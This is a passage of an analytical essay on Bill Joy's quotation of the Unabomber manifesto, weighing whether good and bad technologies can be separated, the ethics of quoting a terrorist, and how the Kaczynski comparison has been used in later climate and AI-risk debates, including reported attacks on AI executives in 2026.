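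Moen's comparison is fairer. He counts Joy among the thinkers who share some of Kaczynski's worries, although people usually place them "at the opposite side" of the debate about new technologies. The others are Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who both favor using technology to enhance human beings. Savulescu and Ingmar Persson argued that human moral psychology evolved for small tribes and cannot cope with the powers that technology now provides. Savulescu shares Kaczynski's fear, but his remedies include more surveillance and using drugs or other means to make people more cooperative, which Kaczynski would have regarded as what he was fighting.

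### Whether good and bad technology can be separated

The last row of the table matters most to the dispute, because relinquishment can only work if people can give up some technologies and keep the rest. Kaczynski denied this, and he argued for his view at length in paragraphs 121 to 133:

1. Technologies depend on one another. Progress in medicine needs chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and a rich society to pay for the equipment.
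2. Even a plainly good advance has bad effects, as in the example of diabetes.
3. A technology that people can take or leave at first may become compulsory. Cars took nothing away from people who preferred to walk, until cities spread out so far that most people could no longer walk to work.
4. Once a society depends on a technology, it cannot give it up except for something more advanced.
5. Laws, customs and ethical codes all break down eventually, while the technology they restrain "would remain waiting".

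Kaczynski compared freedom to a man whose stronger neighbor keeps demanding some of his land. Each time they compromise on half of what the neighbor asked for, and eventually the neighbor has all the land.

The first step is the weakest, because it shows that medicine needs a broad scientific base but not that every branch of technology needs every other. A hospital that depends on chemistry can still do without nerve gas. Kaczynski's own example of a technology that depends on industry was the refrigerator, which needs a power supply, factory-made parts and a suitable gas. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit chlorofluorocarbons, the gases most refrigerators then used, because they were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers switched to other gases, and people kept their refrigerators.

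Kaczynski could have replied with paragraph 139, where he allowed that a rational plan might one day settle environmental problems because doing so is in the system's long-term interest. He thought that protecting freedom is not in the system's interest, so restraints meant to protect it will fail. But if that is his position, he has given up the general claim that people cannot remove the bad parts of technology, and is left with a claim only about the loss of freedom. Joy was mainly afraid of plagues and runaway machines that could kill everyone, including the people who run governments and corporations. By Kaczynski's reasoning, a restraint against extinction should have a better chance than one that protects freedom.

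The fifth step is harder to answer, and Joy's favorite precedent, the American decision to stop developing biological weapons, supports it to some extent. Joy called that decision "a shining example", but the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly built up the largest biological weapons program in history, which Russia admitted to in 1992. The United States gave up biological weapons without giving up antibiotics, so the separation was possible, but it was much harder to make everyone do it.

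Kaczynski later argued, in Moen's summary of *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), that groups that hold back from using a technology tend to lose out to those that don't, so moderation dies out. A country that burns only renewable fuel, for instance, leaves more oil and coal for its rivals. Moen agrees that this is a problem for anyone who hopes to control technology. It counts against relinquishment by one country and explains why Joy wanted a treaty with inspections, but countries would probably be strongly tempted to cheat on such a treaty.

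### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered Gilder and Vigilante on his website in 2001. He shared their opposition to relinquishing broad areas of technology, but he agreed with Joy that the dangers were possible and criticized them for doubting it. He also accepted Kaczynski's claim that nobody can remove the bad parts of technology and keep only the good. He rejected Kaczynski's conclusion that people should get rid of all of it, because he thought the benefits outweighed the harm.

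He then used the claim against Joy. If the benefits and the dangers come from the same knowledge, nobody can give up the dangerous part of genetics, nanotechnology or robotics without also losing the cures and the cheap energy. In other essays of the time he argued that this was especially true of nanotechnology, because engineers in almost every industry are making things smaller and all this work eventually leads there, so there is no single project for a government to stop. He proposed giving up only narrow parts of a technology. For example, under a guideline from the Foresight Institute, founded by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, engineers would not build machines able to replicate in the natural environment. He relied on defenses against the remaining dangers, as programmers do against computer viruses.

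If Kaczynski was right that the parts of technology can't be separated, people can either keep it all and manage the dangers, as Kurzweil wanted, or get rid of it, as Kaczynski wanted. Joy wanted neither, but anyone who tried to carry out relinquishment would have to ban more and more neighboring research to make the ban effective, and might end up much closer to Kaczynski's goal than Joy intended.

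This is the best argument for Gilder and Vigilante's second complaint, because it replaces a resemblance between two men with a reason, which readers can check, why one proposal might turn into the other. But it weakens their first complaint. Kurzweil, who also opposed relinquishment, built an argument on the manifesto's claim that the good and bad parts of technology are inseparable, which he judged correct. If agreeing with Kaczynski about something means adopting his stance, then Kurzweil adopted it more thoroughly than Joy did. Kaczynski's case for revolution rests on that claim, since reform would be possible if the parts could be separated. Nothing in the three paragraphs Joy quoted is as important to the manifesto.

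Kurzweil returned to the point in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he granted that people would rightly resist Kaczynski as an authority but still thought Kaczynski was right about how entangled the benefits and risks are. This is the correct way to treat the source, because Kurzweil did not ask anyone to trust Kaczynski and said where he disagreed with him.

Joy could have answered him in several ways, most simply by saying that some technologies are easier to separate than others. Joy wrote that his main concern about genetic engineering was "narrower": that someone could use it to create a plague. A rule against making pathogens more contagious would not affect the vitamin-enriched rice he was willing to accept. But this answer brings Joy close to Kurzweil's finer level of relinquishment, and the two would then be arguing about which lines of research to stop. Joy never named those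 lines, so he would have had trouble winning that argument.

Joy had also admitted that checking compliance gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. This concedes a lot to Kurzweil, but it concerns what inspectors can see. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may own the same equipment and still be doing different things.

A stronger answer starts from Kaczynski's fourth step. If people cannot give up a technology once they depend on it, or easily separate its good effects from its bad ones, they have the most reason to be careful before they adopt it. Joy's essay makes a similar point about knowledge, that ideas "can't be put back in a box" and, unlike uranium, don't need to be mined or refined. Kaczynski was writing mostly about cars, electricity and telephones, which people already had, while Joy was writing about self-replicating machines and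 engineered plagues, which nobody had yet built.

Finally, Joy could have accepted that the benefits and dangers are inseparable and still argued that some fields are not worth having. In 2000 there were about six billion people, so a technology with a one percent chance of killing everyone would cause 60 million deaths on average, not counting the loss of future generations. Kurzweil's conclusion holds only if the benefits are larger than that or the risk is much smaller. Joy quoted him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which is weak support for going ahead. Kurzweil could repeat that a ban would only drive the research underground. That depends on how well governments could enforce a ban, and Kaczynski's crimes have no bearing on it.

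## Whether quoting a terrorist rewards terrorism

A reader could accept everything Kaczynski wrote about dependence on machines and still think Joy was wrong to print it. Kaczynski killed people partly to get an audience, and Joy gave him a bigger one. This objection is about the effects of quoting him, so it doesn't matter whether the passage is true. It needs these steps:

1. Kaczynski killed people to gain readers.
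2. Quoting him gives him readers.
3. Giving a killer what he killed for shows other people that killing works, and some of them will copy him.
4. Treating his writing with respect wrongs the people he killed and injured, and their families.
5. Joy should therefore not have quoted him, even if the passage is correct.

The claims about imitation and respect concern different victims, future and past respectively, so a critic could drop either one and still reach the same conclusion.

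In paragraph 96 of the manifesto, Kaczynski himself admitted that a publisher would probably have rejected the text if he had never done anything violent. To make a lasting impression on the public, he wrote, "we've had to kill people." Barnett (2015) quotes the paragraph in *20 Years Later*, a study of how Kaczynski tried to rouse like-minded extremists.

Kaczynski's claim that he killed to get his message read may have been a late excuse. In his journals he gave revenge as his motive, and he bombed people for years before he fully explained himself to the public. But a would-be imitator will judge the method by its results, and the bombs did get the manifesto read. Few newspapers would have printed it on its merits. The writer Kirkpatrick Sale, himself a critic of technology, called it "a woodenly written term paper" that would put most readers to sleep.

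### The newspapers' bargain

Kaczynski offered to stop killing if The New York Times or The Washington Post printed the manifesto. Penthouse editor Bob Guccione had offered him a regular column, but according to The Independent's *I'm a serial bomber, published, you know*, Kaczynski said he would kill once more if Penthouse printed it instead. He also wanted three follow-up articles printed over the next three years, and reserved the right to commit "non-lethal sabotage" if he didn't get them. The FBI arrested him before the first one was due.

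The New York Times and The Washington Post printed excerpts on August 2, 1995. On September 13 their publishers, Arthur Sulzberger Jr. of the Times and Donald Graham of the Post, met Attorney General Reno and the FBI's director, who urged them to print the whole text. The publishers agreed "for public safety reasons". The Los Angeles Times' *Papers Publish Unabomber's Manuscript* reports Sulzberger's reasoning that printing was "a pretty good deal" if the bomber kept his word, and that if he went on killing, the papers had lost only the cost of the newsprint. The Post included the full text as a supplement in all 850,000 copies of one day's paper, at an estimated cost of $30,000 to $40,000.

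Sulzberger's reasoning leaves out the critics' greatest fear, that publication would encourage other bombers to make demands. Reid Meloy, a forensic psychologist who had followed the case, called the decision to publish "a gross mistake" and said the papers were making the bomber's fantasy real. Rem Rieder, the editor of American Journalism Review, compared it to "turning over a newspaper at gunpoint", as 1995 Blog's *Defying critics to publish the Unabomber manifesto* (2015) recalls. Doug Clifton, the executive editor of the Miami Herald, also thought it would invite more demands, but he told the Los Angeles Times, in *FBI Praises Newspapers for Printing Unabomber's Tract* (1995), that he might have decided differently if he had received the threat himself.

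Defenders of the decision replied that saving lives came first. Jim Freeman, who led the FBI's task force, compared it to the concessions police make to hostage-takers, and said it set no precedent, because officials and editors decide each case separately. The columnist John Leo argued in *Not Publishing the Unabomber's Manifesto Would Produce Harmful Consequences* (1996) that the threat of more killing outweighed the fear of a bad precedent.

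Newspaper editors were evenly split, according to a poll cited by Harper (1995), in *Did the Unabomber Decision Set a Precedent?* He also listed four earlier cases:

- In 1957 the New York Journal-American published writings by George Metesky, the city's "Mad Bomber", and someone recognized a phrase in them. The police caught him.
- In 1974 the San Francisco Examiner printed what the kidnappers of Patty Hearst, its owner's daughter, demanded. They did not release her.
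- In 1976 four newspapers printed a tract by Croatian hijackers, who then surrendered and freed their 62 hostages.
- In 1993 a Dallas radio station broadcast an hour-long sermon by the besieged sect leader David Koresh, who had promised to surrender in return. He broke the promise.

The objection to quoting Kaczynski depends on the claim that seeing violence rewarded leads other people to take it up, but these cases show only whether a particular criminal kept his word or got caught.

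Printing the manifesto led to Kaczynski's arrest, though not quite as planned. His brother David and David's wife read parts of it online in a college library, so the text's availability mattered more than the printed copies of the Post. Ed Fouhy, who ran a center for civic journalism, told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Ethics of Journalism and Unabomber Case*, that printing it had turned out to be a good decision "in retrospect", though he still worried about the precedent. In The New York Times' own report, the publishers had said they were acting solely to save lives, but the benefit that can be proved is that the FBI found Kaczynski. John Seigenthaler, a former newspaper publisher who supported them, had said that helping to catch a killer would not have been a good enough reason to print it.

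By 2000 Kaczynski had been identified and imprisoned, so Joy could not claim that quoting him would save lives or help the police. But Joy was also not giving in to a threat, which was what critics had most disliked about the manifesto's publication in 1995.

### Gelernter and Joy's first footnote

In his essay's first footnote, Joy wrote that the newspapers had published the manifesto "under duress", and that he agreed with David Gelernter's verdict on their decision in *Drawing Life*. Gelernter thought that printing it meant giving in to terrorism, and that the bomber might have been lying anyway, but that printing it might also stop the killing. He would have advised against it, though he added, "I'm glad they didn't ask me. I guess."

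Joy agreed with a man who would have kept the manifesto out of the newspapers, and he said so in a footnote to a 500-word quotation from it. This is awkward but not inconsistent, since someone can oppose publishing a text and still discuss it once it is public. The footnote shows that Joy knew about the problem of rewarding a terrorist, but he applied it to the newspapers and never said whether it also applied to him.

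In *Drawing Life*, Gelernter also criticized the press more broadly. He thought journalists were fascinated by the bomber, were reluctant to call him evil, and wanted to cast the injured as victims, a role Gelernter refused. He blamed an intellectual elite that had lost the habit of moral judgment. In *Bloody-Minded Philosophers*, Tenner calls Gelernter a leading critic of how the media presented the Unabomber and says his protests had little effect.

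Coverage of the bomber gave people plenty to complain about. Dery's *Wild Nature*, an essay on the bomber's popularity among computer enthusiasts, describes a Time cover story titled "Odyssey of a Mad Genius". Dery also quotes Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of Wired, who read the manifesto in September 1995 and wrote of its author, "He is a geek. He is one of us." Kelly admired how tidy the text was and compared it to the bombs. Joy's essay, which also appeared in Wired, contains nothing like this.

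In a 1998 essay in Commentary, "What Do Murderers Deserve?", Gelernter argued that a community executes murderers to proclaim that murder is intolerable. The same idea supports the claim that treating a murderer with respect wrongs the victims, because people show what they think of a murder by how they treat the murderer. A magazine that discusses Kaczynski mainly as an interesting thinker weakens that proclamation, even if it condemns the killings in passing.

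### Whether publicity leads to imitation

There is some evidence that publicity for attacks leads to more of them. The economist Michael Jetter, in *The Effect of Media Attention on Terrorism* (2017), compared American television coverage of Al-Qaeda with the group's later attacks. Coverage and attacks might rise together for some other reason, so he looked at what happened when natural disasters elsewhere pushed Al-Qaeda out of the news. He estimated that one minute of coverage in a 30-minute broadcast caused about one more attack in the following week.

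The evidence on whether one mass killing prompts others is mixed. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues estimated in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (2015) that every ten mass killings with guns in the United States prompted at least three more, with the risk raised for about 13 days. But Lankford and Tomek (2018) found no more clustering than chance would produce among mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013.

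All of this research covers news of recent violence, and the effects it describes last for days or weeks. Joy was writing five years after Kaczynski's last bomb. He quoted a forecast about computers and wrote only a few sentences about the bombings. The studies therefore support a rule against saturating the news with coverage of an attack, but they provide little evidence about quoting the attacker's ideas years later.

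Anders Breivik is a better test, because he wanted readers and he had read Kaczynski. In July 2011 he killed 77 people in Norway. According to GNET, a research network that studies extremism online, he told the court that his main aim was to publicize his manifesto. Two days after the attacks, Hans Rustad, the founder of a Norwegian website where Breivik had posted comments, revealed that Breivik had copied whole paragraphs from Kaczynski. Global Voices' *Norway* (2011) reports that Breivik replaced Kaczynski's "leftist" with "cultural Marxist". Breivik named many of the other writers he used, but SBS's *Shooting suspect used Unabomber texts* notes that he did not credit Kaczynski.

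Breivik's case supports the claim that some people kill to get readers. It also shows that one killer's manifesto can end up in another's, which could not have happened here if Kaczynski's had never been published. But Breivik copied from its first few pages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Oslo butcher parroted Unabomber* (2011). Kaczynski attacks leftists in those pages, which include none of the passage Joy quoted. Breivik had no quarrel with technology. He also didn't need to force a newspaper to publish his manifesto, since he emailed it to about a thousand people shortly before the attacks.

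Later killers did copy Breivik's method. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 named him as an inspiration, and the man who killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022 copied much of the Christchurch killer's manifesto. Both men posted their manifestos online themselves, and admirers spread them. An admirer who spreads a manifesto affects a potential killer very differently from a critic who quotes a paragraph to argue with it.

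Barnett looked for imitators closer to Kaczynski's own cause and found parallels between the manifesto and the Earth Liberation Front, whose members burned buildings and wrecked equipment in the United States from 1996. Both favored simple messages and continual attacks on property or people they blamed for harming nature. Barnett suggests only that the manifesto may have served as a catalyst, and even that may overstate its influence. The group began in England in 1992, before the manifesto was published, and Kaczynski had used radical environmentalist literature to choose two of his victims, so he and the arsonists may have read the same things. The group also tried to avoid killing people, and killing is the part of Kaczynski's method that matters here.

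### How much Joy added

The manifesto was easy to find long before Joy's essay. Dery wrote in 1996 that it seemed to be "everywhere on the Net", and described a newsgroup for the bomber's fans and a website promoting him for president. Sagar (2026), in *Ted Kaczynski's deadly rationalism*, writes that the FBI had expected the public to ignore such a dry text, yet it still sells well and is free online in several languages. Joy can't be responsible for much of the manifesto's spread, since anyone who wanted it could already get it. His excerpt also contained no call to violence.

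The weakness of this defense is that every writer can use it. Each can truthfully say that one more quotation makes almost no difference, but together the quotations make a murderer famous. Joy described technology similarly, as a series of small, sensible steps that add up to something dangerous. If a rule against quoting terrorists is worth having, it has to apply even to writers who each add little to a terrorist's fame.

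A rule against rewarding terrorists with attention would have to cover more than quotation. Newspaper reports, television dramas and biographies brought Kaczynski far more attention than Joy did, and he would probably have minded most if people had discussed his crimes and ignored his ideas. A rule that allowed the dramas but banned quoting the arguments would still let future killers become famous, and it would protect bad ideas from criticism.

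Joy's praise helped Kaczynski more than quoting the manifesto did. Feral House cut the words about murder from Joy's remarks and could then use "some merit in the reasoning" to sell Kaczynski's book. The three paragraphs Joy quoted were no use as advertising, because the publisher already owned the whole text. A writer who wants to avoid rewarding a terrorist should therefore worry less about quoting him than about writing a sentence that his admirers can put on a book cover.

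### The victims

Joy condemned the bombings before conceding any merit in Kaczynski's argument, and he had more reason than most writers to think about the people Kaczynski hurt. He called Gelernter "one of the most brilliant and visionary computer scientists of our time", countering the taunt about "techno-nerds like you" in Kaczynski's 1995 letter to Gelernter. He didn't say whether he had asked Gelernter about using the passage.

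Joy named Kaczynski and quoted 500 words of his manifesto, but he referred to the men Kaczynski killed, Hugh Scrutton, Thomas Mosser and Gilbert Murray, only as "three people". Gelernter complained about this kind of imbalance, and Joy could have corrected it by naming them in one sentence.

Naming Kaczynski only after the passage is harder to defend. A relative of one of the dead might have read the passage in Wired without recognizing it, agreed with it, and then learned that its author had murdered her husband or father. At the sentencing hearing, Mosser's widow, Susan, asked the judge to "keep this creature out of society forever". The surprise was a useful check on most readers' prejudices, but it would have been cruel to a victim's relative. Joy could have kept the test for friends whose reactions he could see in person.

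### Why philosophers discuss him

Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law, argued in The Chronicle of Higher Education in 2018 that scholars should cite relevant work however badly its author behaved, since leaving it out to punish the author is not scholarship. His examples included the logician Gottlob Frege, who was an antisemite. The rule is a good one for Frege, whose antisemitism was not a way to get his logic read. It is less convincing for Kaczynski, because he said that he killed to get his essay read, and citing it gives him part of what he wanted.

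In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Moen accepts that discussing Kaczynski might help to make violence an effective way of spreading ideas, but gives two reasons for doing it anyway. First, the ideas are already widely known, and he thinks the worst situation is for them to be known but not carefully criticized. By showing where Kaczynski goes wrong, he hopes to make him less mysterious and put off some potential followers. Second, some of Kaczynski's worries deserve discussion for their own sake. Moen wants philosophers to treat other dangerous ideologues the same way, separating their factual premises from their moral ones and showing exactly where the reasoning fails.

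Moen contrasts himself with David Skrbina, who he says was the only other academic philosopher to have discussed Kaczynski's ideas in any detail. Skrbina exchanged letters with Kaczynski for many years and called him "a revolutionary for our time", though he did not endorse the violence. The objection about rewards applies far more strongly to Skrbina, because he was helping to build Kaczynski's reputation as a thinker.

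Joy falls somewhere between the two. He meets Moen's first condition, since the passage was already in a newspaper and a book. He only partly meets the second, because he said he felt compelled to confront the argument but never identified a premise he rejected. Kurzweil did better here because he printed the passage to disagree with its author. Moen's defense works for writers who answer what they quote, but Joy mostly used the passage to frighten readers into taking the subject seriously.

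### What Joy could have done instead

Joy could have paraphrased the passage without credit. Kaczynski would have gained nothing, but Joy would have been passing off someone else's argument as his own. Any reader of Kurzweil's book might have noticed, and being caught copying the Unabomber would have embarrassed Joy far more than quoting him openly. Readers who didn't know the source would also have had one less reason to look for what the passage left out.

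Joy could have made an equally strong case for relinquishment without quoting a murderer. Samuel Butler and Norbert Wiener had both warned earlier about dependence on machines, and Joy was already drawing on Moravec. But Kaczynski described people drifting into dependence more clearly than any of them, and his was the account that had troubled Joy. Leaving it out would have made Joy's explanation of how he came to write the essay less honest.

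Joy could also have named Kaczynski first. The same words would have reached the same readers, so this would not satisfy anyone who thinks that quoting a killer encourages others. But naming him first would have been fairer to the victims' families and would have prevented some of the confusion about who wrote what. It would also have removed the test of the reader's prejudices, which was useful but not necessary to Joy's argument.

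Joy's best choice was probably to name Kaczynski, quote the two or three sentences about drifting into dependence, and say which of them seemed right. He could still have argued that a lone killer with a biologist's training would be far more dangerous, because that argument depends on Kaczynski's crimes, not his writing. Instead he printed all three paragraphs, including the one about the elite, which he hardly discussed.

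## The Unabomber comparison in later arguments for limiting technology

Since 2000, some writers on technology have cited Joy's quotation of Kaczynski. Some critics of restraint, meaning any proposal to slow, limit or forgo a technology, have compared its advocates to Kaczynski without mentioning Joy. A few people who had read Kaczynski went on to attack scientists or companies, or allegedly planned to. Only the citations of Joy can be a direct effect of his essay, because the manifesto had been online since 1995 and the critics and attackers could have found it without reading Wired.

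### Writers who cited Joy

Kaczynski himself cited Joy in the foreword to *Technological Slavery*. He claimed that technological progress was leading to inevitable disaster and that this was "not an eccentric opinion", since Joy, the British astronomer Martin Rees and the conservative American judge Richard Posner had all written about catastrophes that technology might cause. He pointed out that none of them was a radical, and that Joy and Rees had devoted their lives to technology and so would hardly fear it without good reason. He did not mention that Joy's article had quoted him.

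Joy's warning deserves more attention because he had a reason not to give it, but it supports less than Kaczynski wanted. Joy proposed relinquishment because he thought people could still avoid the disaster, whereas Kaczynski went on to deny that anyone could control, restrain or guide the development of technology. Joy's warning was also not fully independent of Kaczynski. Joy's fear that machines would supplant people came partly from reading three paragraphs of Kaczynski's manifesto, so Kaczynski was to some extent citing himself by citing Joy. Joy's fear of plagues and self-replicating machines came from elsewhere.

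Kaczynski was probably not to blame for the doctored endorsement that Feral House printed at the front of the same book. In an author's note, he wrote that he had no control over how the publisher promoted the book and that he expected to find the promotion offensive.

Kaczynski was much ruder about technologists like Kurzweil, who had brought his passage to Joy. In *The Techies' Wet Dreams*, he treated belief in the Singularity, the point at which technological progress supposedly becomes explosively fast, as a religion. He called it "Technianity", with the Singularity as its Judgment Day and the "techies" as its elect, and cited a book by Kurzweil among others.

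The anarchist writer John Zerzan, who opposes civilization as well as industry, also defended the manifesto, though not the bombings, and befriended Kaczynski (Dodge 2010, *Profile of an Anarchist*). Zerzan had been writing about the manifesto since 1995, so Joy's essay did not prompt his interest in it. Their alliance did not last, and Kaczynski wrote a long critique arguing that anarchists like Zerzan sentimentalized hunter-gatherer life.

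Kurzweil continued to argue against relinquishment. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, given at a congressional hearing in April 2003, Kurzweil (2003) said that devices were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, so most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. He added that people still suffered so much that they had "a moral imperative" to continue the pursuit of knowledge, which Joy wanted to limit. Joy's essay had made nanotechnology's dangers famous, but later that year Congress still authorized about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years.

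In the preface he later added to *Tidings of Joy (NOT)*, James Woudhuysen wrote that many people had agreed with the manifesto in 1995 and with Joy in 2000, and that Joy's views had since become "completely mainstream", giving Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as examples. He offers no evidence that any of these developments led to the next. Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, but he could have found that idea in many places, including a century of science fiction.

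Several prominent readers of Kaczynski came to the manifesto independently of Joy. Kevin Kelly of Wired, who had read it in 1995, devoted a chapter of *What Technology Wants* (2010) to it, titled "The Unabomber Was Right". Joe Allen, a writer for Steve Bannon's *War Room*, described in joebot.xyz's *"The Unabomber" Ted Kaczynski Pulls the Plug* (2023) how he found the text on a web page in 1997. He was chilled by the line about machines being "in effective control", one of the most famous in the passage that Joy quoted three years later.

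### The Heartland billboard

In May 2012 the Heartland Institute, a libertarian think tank that campaigns against mainstream climate science, put Kaczynski's mug shot on an electronic billboard beside an expressway near Chicago. The caption read, "I still believe in Global Warming. Do you?" The Christian Science Monitor's *Heartland Institute's digital billboards make bombastic comparisons* quotes the institute's explanation that the most prominent advocates of global warming were not scientists but "murderers, tyrants, and madmen". The institute planned to show Charles Manson and Fidel Castro on later billboards.

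Using Kaczynski to discredit concern about global warming is guilt by association, since his crimes have no bearing on the temperature of the atmosphere. The climate scientist Ken Caldeira replied that Kaczynski also believes the world is round. Kevin Borgia, who ran a wind energy group in Illinois, pointed out that Hitler had believed in gravity.

The institute's facts were weak too. It said it had chosen people who had publicly called man-made warming a crisis and demanded drastic action to stop it. *Heartland Suggests (and Quickly Retracts) That Believing in Climate Change Puts You* (2012), a National Wildlife Federation post, cites a news report that the words "climate change", "global warming" and "carbon" do not appear in the manifesto. Kaczynski mentioned the greenhouse effect once, in paragraph 169, in a short list of environmental problems whose results he said nobody could know,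 but he did not demand action on it.

Heartland's allies objected almost at once. Bangor Daily News' *Plug pulled on controversial global warming billboard* (2012) reports that James Sensenbrenner, a Republican congressman due to headline the institute's conference, threatened to stay away, and that Anthony Watts, who ran a popular website for climate skeptics, compared the billboard to a food fight. The institute's president, Joseph Bast, switched the billboard off after about a day. He called it an experiment, refused to apologize, and said he had wanted to make "an emotional appeal" to people who weren't following the debate. *Unabomber billboard continues to hurt Heartland Institute* (Kuipers, 2012) reports that the insurers State Farm and USAA then withdrew their support.

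The comparison probably failed because it insulted too many people. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate at Yale, noted that Heartland was grouping terrorists with the Pentagon, the leaders of world religions and a majority of Americans. Joy played no part in the episode. Like the 1990s quizzes that mixed Al Gore's sentences with Kaczynski's, the billboard relied only on the claim that a famous villain shared an opinion with the other side.

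### The comparison in disputes over AI

Arguments over limiting technology became much more prominent after 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects old scares about new technology, made the comparison in a headline calling the Unabomber an "AI doomer", a mocking name for people who think AI may well kill everyone.

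Sagar made a subtler version of the charge in the online magazine UnHerd in November 2026. According to a sentence printed under Kaczynski's photograph, something has gone seriously wrong with any worldview "only a few premises away from that of the Unabomber". UnHerd filed the article under effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by calculation, and rationalism, a community devoted to reasoning better. Much of the early worry about extinction from AI came from these two groups.

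Gilder and Vigilante had accused Joy of sharing Kaczynski's stance without his tactics, and Sagar's sentence turns that into a matter of distance. It helps to set out the premises:

1. Modern technology is likely to end in disaster for humanity.
2. No law, treaty or reform can prevent this.
3. The collapse of industrial society would be better than its continuation.
4. Killing people is an acceptable way to bring the collapse about.

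Joy accepted a weaker form of the first premise and rejected the rest. Campaigners for a treaty to pause AI accept the first premise for one technology, and by asking for a treaty they reject the second. They are "a few premises away" from Kaczynski, but he became a bomber because of those premises. Counting premises also ignores how much each one matters, since a pacifist who changes his mind only about whether killing is wrong becomes a different kind of person.

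A better objection is that someone who accepts the first premise may have no reason to stop at lawful methods. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, published in April 2026, asks "what moral framework permits you to only write strongly worded op-eds" if the threat is truly existential. It argues that utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, must accept more extreme responses as the harm grows, and that petitions will look like moral failure once they have visibly failed. Hal Finney made much the same argument about Joy on the Extropians list in 2000.

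The argument has the same weakness as Finney's, because a consequentialist also has to believe that the violence would work. Several companies in more than one country are building similar systems. If someone kills the head of one, a deputy takes over and the rivals carry on, while the public sympathizes with the victim and governments become less willing to listen to the killer's side. A killer who wanted a treaty would make one less likely. Many people who fear extinction are also not utilitarians and think murder is wrong whatever it achieves.

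People who build AI hold the frightening premise too. When Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, he said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (quoted in Merchant, 2026, *AI may "kill all humans," industry leaders say*). If that belief naturally led to violence, many people at AI companies would be suspected of it.

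Critics who make this comparison found their best example in a 2023 Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He called for shutting down advanced AI development worldwide and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He meant that states should use force to uphold an international agreement. Any ban on a dangerous technology ultimately depends on force, including the inspections that Joy wanted. But a reader who skims the article may not notice that governments would order the airstrike.

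Other critics of limiting technology have used different comparisons. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen compared believers in AI risk to apocalyptic cults. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, mentions lectures in which another investor, Peter Thiel, warned of a Luddite Antichrist. The Washington Post reported that Thiel named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples. Greenfield (2026), in *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats*, called the anti-AI movement a moral panic and stressed its contacts with Chinese academics who work on AI governance. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, attacked the movement's advocates for modeling themselves on the 1980s nuclear freeze campaign, and repeated the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the freeze was an idea of "unmatched strategic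 vacuity".

Rothman's comparison is harsh but much fairer than the one with Kaczynski. The freeze was a mass movement that used marches, petitions and ballots, as AI protesters do, and a critic can debate whether its policy would have worked.

The Unabomber comparison also fits badly when the people asking for restraint run the industry. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the United States government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. In September, the heads of several of these companies called for a slowdown. Some of the sharpest replies questioned their motives. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said in its *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that people couldn't trust "self-interested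 billionaires" but should believe them about the danger. She wanted strict regulation, including accountability for harm that AI companies had already done.

### Attacks by people who had read Kaczynski

The clearest case of violence against scientists in Kaczynski's name happened in Mexico. On August 8, 2011, a parcel bomb at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology and Higher Education near Mexico City injured Armando Herrera Corral, a computer scientist who directed the campus's technology-transfer center, and Alejandro Aceves López, a robotics researcher. The next day, as Leigh Phillips reported in Nature in 2012, a group calling itself Individuals Tending Towards Savagery claimed the attack in a long online statement against nanotechnology. The statement praised Kaczynski and warned of tiny machines that would copy themselves without human help.

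Joy had made the same fear famous, so this is the most likely place to find a link between his essay and violence. But the idea came from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which Joy also drew on, so the resemblance does not show that the group had read Joy. The group later gave up Kaczynski's hope of a revolution and began to treat attacks as worthwhile in themselves.

Sean Fleming, a political theorist who worked through Kaczynski's papers, argued in *The Unabomber and the Origins of Anti-Tech Radicalism* (2021) that the manifesto founded an ideology distinct from green anarchism, though people often confuse the two. He traced its main ideas to Jacques Ellul, the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. If he is right, Kaczynski's followers are drawn to a whole theory of human needs and industrial society, and the passage on intelligent machines is a small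 part of it.

Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with murdering Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024, is a more ambiguous case. Sagar reports that Mangione had reviewed Kaczynski's ideas on Goodreads in January 2024. In his journal, Mangione complained that Kaczynski's indiscriminate killing would put ordinary people off, and he thought targeted killings would work better. But his grievance was with health insurance, and Sagar concedes that we will probably never know how much direct influence Kaczynski had on him.

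In 2026 the targets included AI companies and people who supported them. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) lists several incidents. On April 6 someone fired 13 shots at the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center, and left a note opposing data centers. Neither Gibson nor his son was hurt. Four days later a man attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with an incendiary device. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and addresses of AI executives. He pleaded not guilty to charges that included attempted murder.

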